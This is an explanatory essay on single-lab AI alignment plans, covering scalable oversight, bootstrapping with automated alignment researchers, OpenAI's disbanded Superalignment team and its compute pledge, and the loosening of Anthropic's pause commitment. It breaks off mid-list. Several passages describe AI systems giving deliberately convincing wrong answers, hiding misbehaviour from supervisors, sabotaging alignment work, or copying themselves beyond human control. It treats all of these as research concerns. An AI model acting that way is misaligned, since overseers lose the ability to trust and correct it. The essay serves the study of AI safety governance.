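# Coordination, governance and the choice of values in single-lab AI alignment plans

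## What a single-lab alignment plan is and what critics say it omits

A single-lab alignment plan is an AI company's published account of how it intends to align the models it builds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have each published material of this kind. "Alignment" here means intent alignment, roughly as the researcher Paul Christiano defined it. An AI system is aligned in this sense when it is trying to do what the person or group it works for wants it to do. "Trying" refers to what the system's behaviour is directed at, which can be judged without settling whether a machine has wishes. The system's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions or interests it serves.

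The definition is deliberately narrow, so an aligned system can still make honest mistakes, and its principal can still want something terrible. Critics of single-lab plans start from this narrowness and argue that a company could achieve everything in its plan and still leave the world in a bad state, because the plan does not address competition between developers, control over the company's own decisions, the choice of values, harmful users or the combined effect of many AI systems. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on what the plans are for.

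### Supervising work that people cannot check

AI companies shape their models' behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This depends on the raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They usually can with a poem or an email, but when they judge a huge body of software, or a research proposal in a field they don't know, they may approve work that only looks right. Training then strengthens whatever made it look right.

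Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, illustrated the problem in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If people give a thumbs-up to white papers they find sensible, enough of that feedback will train a model to write white papers that seem sensible. But those ratings are very weak evidence of whether a year-long project based on a paper would succeed. She contrasted this with computer code, where the check is quick and hard to fake because the program either runs or it doesn't.

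The problem is worse if the system's aims differ from its principal's, because it might then give convincing wrong answers deliberately. Penalising the misbehaviour that people catch may also train it to hide the rest.

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods, mostly AI-assisted, of judging AI work that humans cannot reliably judge unaided. One model might search another model's code for errors and show the human rater where to look, or break a long argument into steps short enough for a person to follow. The human still makes the final judgment. Researchers do not yet know how well these methods will work as AI work becomes harder for humans to judge.

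### The bootstrapping idea

Even with better oversight, someone must still work out how to align systems far more capable than today's, and AI companies increasingly plan to have other AI systems do it. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at about the level of a human expert. Cotra finds some version of this idea in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, wrote that it sounds "circular, almost satirical", and then asked whether it is actually a bad plan.

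In a single-lab alignment plan, a company first uses existing methods to align a model of roughly human research ability. The alignment doesn't have to be perfect. The model need not be smarter than the best human experts, because many copies can run at once and work much faster than a person. It needs no access to the open internet, and it need not reveal everything it knows about a question, provided that it is sometimes useful and does not sabotage the work. The company then sets a great many copies to work on alignment, and its staff, with AI assistance, sort the good results from the bad. They use the good ones to align a more capable successor, which does the research for the generation after it, and so on. Humans have to get the first step right and keep checking the work, but they never have to solve alignment for a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person.

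This approach is attractive for two reasons. Skilled alignment researchers are scarce, whereas a company with money can buy more computing power. Judging an idea is also often easier than having one, so a person who could not come up with a good proposal might still pick the best out of a hundred.

The second of these premises is important, but it may not hold. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* warns that the advantage of grading research over producing it "might be small". It cites a 2021 dispute between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's best-known thinkers, over how abruptly AI would take off, which left observers confused about who was right. Automated researchers could generate many such arguments, with reasonable points on each side and nobody able to tell which are correct. The post proposes training AI agents to get better at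 correcting their own beliefs as a remedy, so it raises a serious doubt about the premise but doesn't claim to refute it.

Cotra says the plan also needs a period of at least six months or a year in which AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. If AI systems pass through this stage in days, the plan won't have enough time. Their abilities could also arrive in an unlucky order. A system might excel at capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful whether or not it makes it safer, and be useless for everything else. Alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning work, which makes it easier to automate. But the resemblance also means that a company with an automated alignment researcher probably has, or nearly has, an automated capabilities researcher too.

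Another obvious objection is that a misaligned helper would have reason to do the job badly. Cotra accepts this, and adds that it applies equally to work on defences against biological weapons or anything else that would make a takeover harder. She is still fairly optimistic. People have often used a technology against the problems it created (police used cars to catch criminals who had them), and she thinks the same could work here if the companies watch the window closely and don't rush through it.

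### A company that succeeds

An imaginary company, Alder, has an alignment plan that works. Alder trains a model more capable than any of its staff. Its oversight methods catch every deception, alignment carries over from each generation of automated researchers to the next, and the finished system does exactly what the company wants.

Alder still has rivals. Its safety work took months of testing and a good deal of computing power, and may have reduced its model's performance. The field calls this burden the alignment tax. A competitor that skips this work can release sooner, and one that fears falling behind has a reason to skip it. This pressure to cut safety work or delays because others may get ahead is called race dynamics. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, by Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo, describes a similar pressure among AI systems themselves, where the less closely people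 supervise a system, the greater its speed advantage over supervised competitors. The paper says this already happens to a limited extent in high-frequency trading. Alder can lower the alignment tax for everyone by sharing its methods, but it cannot make anyone use them, and building a well-behaved model does not by itself stop a rival from deploying a dangerous one.

If Alder's safety staff find that their tests no longer work on its next model, somebody must have the authority to stop the training run and keep it stopped while investors and customers complain. The chief executive, the board or a regulator could have that authority, but quite possibly nobody does. The aligned system can't settle who decides, since it does what its principal wants, and the principal is whoever wins that dispute. This is a matter of governance: the rules, institutions and decision rights that determine how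 AI is built and used, inside a company or across society. Governance from outside also gets harder as a company's technological lead grows. *Alignment is not all you need* finds traditional approaches inadequate for enforcing regulations against an actor with overwhelming technological superiority.

Someone has to decide what Alder wants. Its system will talk to very large numbers of people who disagree about religion, sex, politics and what parents may decide for their children, and it has to respond to all of them. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also serves the wider society its actions affect. Alder's system has full direct alignment but may have no social alignment. Korinek and Balwit want people to be explicit about whose goals a system serves.

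Some of Alder's customers will intend harm. Using an AI system to cause harm on purpose is called misuse, and a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful to a fraudster as well as to a hospital. Alder can train the model to refuse, which amounts to putting its own wishes above the customer's. It then has to decide what the model should refuse, recognise customers who lie about their purposes, and keep thieves from copying the model and removing the refusals. Refusals that Alder controls offer little protection if the person who intends harm runs Alder.

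If every rival also succeeds as completely as Alder did, the world will be multipolar, with many powerful AI systems serving different principals. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers this case for superintelligent systems under human control. It tentatively concludes that humanity could survive a handful of such systems controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the systems find ways to coordinate that no human has yet thought of. Things can go wrong in such a world even if nobody is malicious. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver can behave sensibly and still be delayed.

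Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. Having fewer developers would reduce racing but give more power to those that remain. Wide access to advanced AI would keep the first company to develop it from dominating everyone else, but would also give it to people who would misuse it. *Alignment is not all you need* doubts that wide access would even produce fairness, since openly released models favour whoever owns the most computing power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post about how AI could lead to very bad outcomes, is particularly worried about concentration of power. It is wary of any remedy that reduces competition among AI providers, reserves advanced AI for a few people or cedes more control to a supposedly good AI, and it favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. So critics who say that Alder neglected coordination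 with its rivals may want the opposite of what is wanted by those who say it neglected concentration of power.

### What alignment researchers had already said

People who work on alignment already know this. Cotra, in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* (2023), wrote that perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, and that this is "not enough to ensure AI is good for the world". She gave the example that Google could use perfect alignment techniques to train models that would be fully motivated to increase its advertising revenue, and just as motivated to sell its customers' private information or censor videos critical of Xi Jinping if Google asked.

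The problems that she listed as remaining after alignment were these:

- misuse
- inequality
- errors where the stakes are high
- the chain of command, or who may give a system its orders
- security
- global stability
- preference aggregation, or how to combine what many different people want
- unsettled questions in philosophy, including what makes anything right or wrong in the first place

Most of Alder's troubles are on it. Inequality, high-stakes errors and the philosophical questions go beyond them.

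People in the field disagree about how much "aligned" differs from "good". A system told to raise advertising revenue has to understand that its principal does not want the planet covered in ad servers, or the chief executive manipulated into approving whatever the system does. On one view, a powerful system that understands this has most of what good judgement requires, so the remaining gap is small. The reply is that an ordinary scientist also knows what other people would find appalling, and can do useful work without being fit to rule the world. This reply seems right for Cotra's example, where a system that removes the videos may understand that the people who made them object, but acts for Google, not for them. The gap may be small when the danger is a bizarre misreading of an instruction, but it is wide when the principal wants exactly what it asked for.

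### Three charges

If alignment researchers have said all this themselves, the complaint that their employers "neglect" it needs clarifying. It can mean three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

One criticism is that the company overclaims by asserting that solving alignment will be enough for AI to go well. Readers can check this against what the company wrote, and a plain acknowledgement of the other problems largely answers it. This is the easiest charge to make and probably the easiest to rebut, although a company that uses "aligned" loosely to mean "good" can give readers that impression without asserting it.

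Another criticism is that the company admits other problems exist, but nobody has the job of dealing with them, whether a team inside the company, another organisation or a public body. A narrow plan is not a fault in itself if someone else is responsible for the problems it leaves out. Testing this charge therefore requires looking beyond the plan to find out whether anyone is.

The last is the powerless owner, who has the job on paper but lacks the staff, computing power or veto needed to do it. The evidence is in budgets, vetoes and what happened when safety work conflicted with a release.

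In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra observed that the companies plan to turn AI labour towards safety at the critical moment but make no quantitative claims about how much of it. They will be under tremendous pressure from competitors at that point. Her guess was that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put only 100 of them on safety, and she thought the plan was more likely to fail this way than because alignment turned out to be too hard. Companies could agree to reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety, but that would probably conflict with antitrust law. A legal requirement would need regulators with enough technical knowledge to say what counts as safety research, and in her view such regulators don't really exist yet.

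## OpenAI's alignment plan: what it covered and what it left to others

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and it gave the work to a new team with a four-year deadline. The team lasted less than a year. It is a good test of the three charges because OpenAI had published the team's purpose, one of the team's leaders spent hours explaining to interviewers what fell outside that purpose, and people who knew its work later described how the company treated the team.

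### The plan of August 2022

Most of the plan predates the team. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, has three parts: training AI systems on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI work, and training them to do alignment research. Each part is used where the one before it is no longer enough.

Training on human feedback already worked fairly well. OpenAI had used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and people preferred InstructGPT to a model a hundred times larger without this training. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and wasn't always truthful. Leike and his co-authors didn't expect human feedback to be enough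 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most things.

OpenAI supported the second pillar with an experiment in which it trained a model to write critical comments on summaries, then gave the comments to some human reviewers and not to others. Reviewers who had the comments found 50% more flaws, and the comments still helped when people had deliberately written summaries that looked plausible but were wrong. Leike later told 80,000 Hours that the comments don't have to be good on average, because a reviewer can discard the bad ones and keep the one that points to a flaw they would have missed.

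The third pillar is bootstrapping, in which human researchers move from writing alignment research to reviewing it. OpenAI thought that "narrower" systems, with human-level ability only in the relevant fields, would be enough, and that these would be easier to align than a general system. It acknowledged that this might be wrong. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it had been properly aligned, in which case it would come too late to help. OpenAI also admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and in robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving well in unusual conditions or when someone tries to trick it.

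OpenAI's alignment plan gave two sentences to the question of whose values a system should follow. OpenAI listed "deciding to whom these systems should be aligned" among several significant challenges it had to solve to achieve its mission, then added that "we do not discuss them in this post", without directing readers to an answer elsewhere.

### Three steps, four years and a fifth of the computing power

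OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) raised the goal from aligning AGI to aligning superintelligence. It was also blunter about the methods in use at the time, which depended on human supervision and so "will not scale to superintelligence". Leike would lead the new team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist. They proposed three steps for aligning the first automated alignment researcher.

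The first was a training method that would still work on tasks too hard for people to judge. It combined scalable oversight with work on generalisation, or what a model does in cases that nobody checks. Leike's example was a model that writes code. Training might teach it to avoid writing bugs, or only to avoid writing bugs that humans find, and it would behave the same either way whenever a human is looking. One way to study this is to train a strong model on the error-prone answers of a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisor, and measure how close the strong model gets to the accuracy it would have reached with correct answers.

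The second step, validation, was to check whether the training had worked, using methods kept separate from it. Leike compared this to not training on the test. If staff found signs of deception inside a model and trained it until the signs went away, they would probably end up with a useless detector rather than an honest model. OpenAI had already tried to automate the search of a model's internals by having GPT-4 write an explanation for each of roughly 300,000 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Most of the explanations were not very good, but the method covered the whole network, which no team of people could have done by hand.

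Leike also described a test in which researchers make two versions of one base model, one that flags code as buggy and one that describes the bugs. If the first flags a piece of code and the second describes no bug, the model has detected a problem that its description leaves out. The size of that gap is a rough measure of how much the human supervisor is missing.

The third step was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the other methods detected them. The misbehaviour could be trivial, such as secretly running code that does nothing, so long as the researchers could measure whether it got past their checks.

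In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. He wanted AI systems to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, since people who only have to do one task in a hundred can get through roughly a hundred times as much research. The systems would work on small, separate tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, so that no single system had to pursue a goal over years. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires seeing the big picture. Leike answered that people could put the broader goals into the instructions and judge the suggested direction themselves. He accepted that this would make the system less capable, because an AI system used for in-house research doesn't have to compete in a market and can bear a higher alignment tax than a product could.

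He also corrected a common misreading of the plan. The team's job was to ensure that a system good at machine-learning research could be trusted once it existed, not to build that system. He expected somebody to build one "whether OpenAI does it or not". The plan therefore took the arrival of automated capabilities research as given, and whether or how fast to build it was outside the team's remit.

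OpenAI stated other limits in the announcement. It wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require, "among other things, new institutions for governance", as well as a solution to alignment. It described the team as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on "misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and discrimination, addiction and overreliance, and others". It said it was actively engaging with experts from other disciplines on the "related sociotechnical problems" of aligning a superintelligence.

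These sentences count against the charge that OpenAI overclaimed, because they present alignment as necessary but say that something else is necessary too. *AISN #14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, pointed out that "human intent" isn't a single thing and that different people's intentions would need some compromise, but it also granted that OpenAI knew its technical work needed governance beside it. The strongest claim in the announcement was that a focused effort could solve the core technical challenges in four years. That may well have been overconfident about how difficult alignment is, but it made no claim about what alignment would achieve.

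### What Leike said was not his job

Leike went further in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded about two weeks after the announcement. Rob Wiblin asked him what backup plans humanity should have if the team failed. Leike answered partly by listing what would remain to be done if it succeeded:

- making AI follow some notion of democratic values, and not whatever technology companies decide on their own
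- dealing with misuse
- stopping somebody else from building unaligned AI, which aligning OpenAI's models does nothing to prevent
- making sure that AI helps marginalised groups and doesn't just give more power to people who already have it
- avoiding structural risks

He explained the last of these. If everyone solves alignment and every company has systems that do what it wants, companies will align those systems to maximise returns to their shareholders and become extremely good at it. Things that shareholders don't pay for, such as clean air, will be neglected. He compared this to global warming, where people understand the basic problem but economic activity keeps making it worse.

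This is close to the critics' case against single-lab plans, and it came from Leike, who was running the best-known one. When a listener asked what gave OpenAI the right to develop AGI without democratic input, he called it an excellent question and said that people should have a say. "This is not what the Superalignment team does," he added, "but I think it's going to be very important." Towards the end, he remarked that so many of the questions were about policy that he often answered that he would love to see someone solve the problem but wasn't working on it himself.

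This is a good answer from a technical researcher, provided someone else was working on the question. Together, the announcement and the interview give a fairly complete picture of who was responsible for what in 2023.

| Problem | Who had the job, according to OpenAI or Leike |
|---|---|
| Misuse of current models | Existing safety work at OpenAI, such as monitoring for abuse and fixing "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to break its rules |
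| Economic disruption, disinformation, bias | Existing work at OpenAI |
| Whether to release a model | OpenAI's internal safety reviews, then the board of its nonprofit parent |
| Other developers' unaligned AI | OpenAI would share its methods; governments, or a future body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to do the rest |
| Democratic input | OpenAI and society at large, with no particular team or institution |
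| Concentration of power | No one |
| Structural risk | No one |

The claim that nobody is responsible is therefore wrong about misuse but roughly right about the risks at the bottom of the table. Structural risk is by definition no single actor's fault, so no company can be responsible for it. That responsibility has to fall to a public body, and the public bodies Leike had in mind didn't exist yet. He said as much about an atomic-energy agency for AI, which he described as something the world would need.

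The team's failure to solve alignment doesn't fit into any row of the table. Wiblin asked what would happen if, after four or eight years, capabilities had raced ahead while alignment remained unsolved. Leike said the team would have to be honest about it and show its evidence, and that this would be the moment to say "Hey, we should all chill out". The leading companies would then have to get together, put more resources into the problem and perhaps slow down. He didn't know whether they would. He preferred to plan for getting no extra time, which is a reasonable way to choose research projects but leaves OpenAI with no procedure for the team's failure.

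### Two kinds of criticism

Outsiders had been picking at the plan since before the team existed. In December 2022 one critic broke the earlier version into six things that had to happen for it to prevent a catastrophe, and rated how well OpenAI and Leike had covered each in what they had published so far:

1. OpenAI builds a model that can help with alignment research. Adequate.
2. It uses the model mainly for that, and slows or stops capabilities research when necessary. Inadequate.
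3. It can evaluate the alignment strategies that the model proposes. Unclear.
4. It can tell when it is safe to move to a more powerful model, and has policies that stop anyone from moving sooner. Unaddressed.
5. It uses a powerful, aligned system to get the world out of the period of acute risk. Unaddressed.
6. It has a plan for working out what people want the future to be like, and for getting there. Unaddressed.

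The first five also have to happen before anybody else builds an unaligned AGI.

It would be unfair to OpenAI to read the last two ratings as faults. Steps 5 and 6 are jobs for governments and the public at least as much as for a company, and the 2022 post explicitly said it wasn't about them. Most people would be worried if an AI company had a finished plan for step 6. Step 4 is different because only OpenAI decides whether to train its next model. Bootstrapping requires that decision at every generation, so a plan that relies on bootstrapping is incomplete without a rule for that decision.

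The 2023 texts only partly filled the gap. OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had done so, and Leike repeated this as his definition of success. But when a listener asked whether the company could commit to not deploying systems above some level of capability without a broad scientific consensus, Leike replied with a prediction rather than a commitment. He said OpenAI would have to convince scientists in the end, because "I don't think the world will let us build something that's catastrophically dangerous".

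On step 2, the critic worried that a company with an AI research assistant would use it for whatever the company already did most of. By the critic's count, OpenAI then had about 100 people working on capabilities and 30 on alignment. The company would also have a respectable excuse for every increase in capability. If the current model doubles the speed of alignment research and a slightly bigger one promises ten times the speed, a well-meaning researcher will want the bigger one, and can point out that all the previous models were safe. A model that good could probably help cure diseases too, so the pressure to continue wouldn't come only from people who wanted money.

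*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* makes a similar argument about product incentives. It also quotes Leike's March 2022 admission that a system close in design to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Leike's answer, which he gave to AXRP, was that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more. This works if both groups get equal amounts of AI labour, so the debate over the technical plan again becomes one about who controls the budget. It doesn't work if a company allocates AI labour the way it allocates everything else, and Cotra guesses that it will, with 100 AI workers out of 100,000 on safety.

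Other critics accepted the division of labour but objected to the method. One long commentary on the July 2023 announcement praised almost everything around the plan: the statement that current techniques won't scale, the size of the pledge, the promise to share results, and OpenAI's saying that alignment was necessary without saying it was sufficient. The commentator also fully agreed with leaving misuse, bias and the rest to other teams, arguing that some people should work on everyday harms while others worked on the hard problem, and that neither group was a distraction from the other.

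But the same commentator thought the core of the plan probably wouldn't work. A human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI, so OpenAI would have to align one before it had the help it was counting on. Small errors may also accumulate as each system aligns the next. Leike planned to check progress by seeing how well OpenAI could align its next model, GPT-5, but this would provide little evidence about superintelligence, because methods that work on today's models may fail on much smarter ones, which was the reason for the project.

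These doubts about whether the plan would work are separate from the wider criticism that single-lab plans cover too little. A person can think OpenAI's method was promising and still think its scope was dangerously small. Evidence that the plan failed technically would not show that it had neglected governance, and the team didn't last long enough to provide much technical evidence either way.

### What happened to the fifth

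OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but the size of this pledge was hard to determine. Leike told 80,000 Hours that "secured to date" covered everything the company had access to and everything it had ordered. He said this was a very large amount and far more than a threefold increase on earlier spending. A sceptical listener had pointed out that the base was fixed while the company's computing power was growing. Leike thought the pledge should be compared with earlier alignment spending rather than with capabilities.

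The pledge can reasonably be read in two ways, which would give alignment very different shares of OpenAI's computing power. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI has 100 chips in the first year and doubles its stock every year, to 800 in the fourth. If the pledge means 20 chips for all four years, alignment gets 20% of the company's computing power in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. If it means the work 20 chips can do in one year, spread evenly over four, alignment gets 5% in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

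The team never found out which reading was right. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for *Fortune*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One said that OpenAI had never set clear metrics, so the promise could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. All of them agreed that the team never got close to the promised amount on any reading. It received far less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, as any OpenAI researcher could, the leadership routinely refused.

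The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. One said the shortage of computing power went back to the team's first days. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. The sources agreed that without Sutskever, the team had no one with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share of computing power.

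In May 2024 Sutskever formally left, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The approach they described put much more weight on testing models under development than on the team's whole subject, theoretical work to make later, more powerful models safe.

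The account of the 20% comes from one outlet and its anonymous sources, who said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It could have argued that work by other groups might have counted, since both the announcement and Leike had made clear that the pledge was to the problem and not to the team. It could also have pointed out that less than one year of the four-year pledge had passed.

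Both defences are weak. Leike said under his own name that his team had struggled for computing power, though a year earlier he had assured listeners that he could make a strong case for more if he needed it. Saving up for a large programme later doesn't readily explain why OpenAI refused small requests from the team it had called its chief research bet. Still, no audit has shown that the 20% was missing, so the safest conclusion is that the company didn't give the team the resources its announcement had led people to expect.

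Of the three charges, the record gives the most support to the one about an owner without power, and that owner was the alignment team. Critics of single-lab plans mostly complain about what the plans leave out. Aligning superintelligence was the one problem that OpenAI had given a named owner, a deadline and a budget, but the team had no say over the chips and no way to enforce the promise. The governance measures the plan most needed were mundane ones, such as a definition of the 20%, a yearly schedule, and somebody outside the research leadership to check that the team got its share.

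The table's row on releasing models also looks weaker in hindsight. Leike had told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's nonprofit board had the final say and could block a release even against the company's commercial interest. Four months later the board used its most basic power and dismissed the chief executive, but he was reinstated within days. Although that dispute was not about releasing a model, a board that cannot enforce a dismissal would probably find it hard to keep a profitable product off the market.

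### The statement of 2025

With the team gone, the most direct successor to its announcement is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 web page. It covers more than the announcement did because it is a statement by the whole company, not a research plan. It sorts AI failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, and it counts censorship, surveillance and personalised propaganda as misuse. Before the Superalignment team existed, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already warned of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption".

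So the later page lists together the problems that the technical plan had left to others, but one problem still falls between them. People and companies may hand more and more decisions to AI because each handover makes sense on its own, until humans have lost control even though nobody misused a system and no system disobeyed. The page's examples of societal disruption are mostly things like inequality, social tension and shifting norms in a society that humans still run, so this loss of control fits that category only loosely.

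OpenAI kept the bootstrapping idea after the team ended. It still believed that it could use growing machine intelligence to align superintelligence, but conceded that this was "not yet proven". According to the page, OpenAI might restrict a model with unacceptable risks to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only the tools that the model had developed. At least one reader took this to cover misaligned models as well as dangerous products, which would mean that OpenAI reserved the right to keep getting research out of a system that it knew was working against it.

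*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that OpenAI had become less candid than in its earlier writing. MIRI is a long-standing critic of the race to build superintelligence, but the response appeared in a series that represents only its individual authors' views. OpenAI's 2023 announcement had named human extinction as a possible outcome, while the 2025 page referred to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". OpenAI now treated uncertainty as a reason to keep building and learn from the results. The response argues that when a company says it may cause extinction, the burden of proof is on the company, not its critics.

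The comparison is convincing on extinction but less so on method. The response objects that the 2025 page offers AI-written critiques as an example of a safety method that scales, although that research dates from June 2022, a year before OpenAI announced that its techniques would not scale. But the techniques OpenAI gave up on in 2023 were those that relied on unaided human judgement, and AI help with evaluation was the first replacement it proposed, so citing the critiques experiment was consistent with that change. The experiment can't show that the method works for anything much harder than summaries.

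The argument about the burden of proof is more fundamental because it concerns step 4 of the six. On this view, nobody knows how capable a model must be to solve alignment, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or whether the first threshold comes before the second. A company that pushes towards the first also pushes towards the second. Leike had accepted in 2022 that the two thresholds might coincide, and had wanted to find out by measurement. The response calls for companies to stop racing in the meantime, but no alignment team could have made that decision for OpenAI, let alone for its rivals.

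OpenAI has since moved slightly towards accepting that such a decision may come. In its later statement *Our principles*, the company says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems before it goes further. In 2023, Leike said he hoped for much the same meeting if his team failed. *Our principles* does not specify what would trigger such a period, or who could declare one if OpenAI preferred to carry on.

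## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the pressure of competition

OpenAI's alignment plan had no rule for when to hold back the next model, although bootstrapping calls for that decision at every generation. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published such a rule in September 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it withdrew this promise, its strictest commitment, largely because it no longer thought that one company should stop while others carried on.

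### What would have triggered a pause

The commitment was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophes. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It put its Claude 2 model at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but aren't yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined the second condition as succeeding at half the tasks on a set list.

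Each level came with its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to be able to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists probably couldn't steal them and stealing them would be expensive even for a state. Before letting anyone use the model, Anthropic had to have experts try hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe, and the experts had to fail.

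Staff would test a model every time its effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin, so that a model couldn't reach the dangerous level of capability between two tests. If a test triggered and the next level's security was ready, staff would put it in place and continue. If it wasn't ready, they would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was, they could write better tests and resume. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already reached the dangerous level, they would lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

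So a dangerous ability would cause a pause only if the matching safeguards were missing, and Anthropic could avoid ever pausing by getting them ready in time. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy, and said it was adopting the whole set of measures unilaterally.

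Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, because other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

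### How the pledge loosened

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the first big change to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. That version extended the emergency exception far beyond rogue states. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A 2025 footnote allowed this reasoning, which a 2023 footnote had rejected.

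Anthropic kept its pledge to pause but added more ways to avoid pausing. When a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If no substitute would do, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause training any new model at least as capable until level 3 security was in place. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

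Anthropic could also avoid a pause by changing the standard it has set for itself. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed level 3 security so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It activated level 3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic says the risks in question came mostly from large numbers of people tricking the model, and that a few employees capable of stealing it added little to those risks. That may be right, but an outsider would still want someone other than Anthropic to approve such a change.

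Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and gives his personal views of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says Anthropic always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a firm promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. But "always" is too generous to the company. In 2023 the exception for rivals covered an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic had expressly refused to treat ordinary competitors' conduct as an excuse. Readers of the first version were therefore right to conclude that Anthropic would stop even if OpenAI didn't.

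### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the threshold that matters most for bootstrapping, a model that could compress into one year two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace. At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover company insiders, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals.

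Anthropic's own promises at that threshold are more modest. It will complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish the results. It says it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. It thinks third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. No body has that authority over every developer, so no one is responsible for putting the industry-wide column into effect.

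The company did keep some promises to hold back, and they depend on its position in the race:

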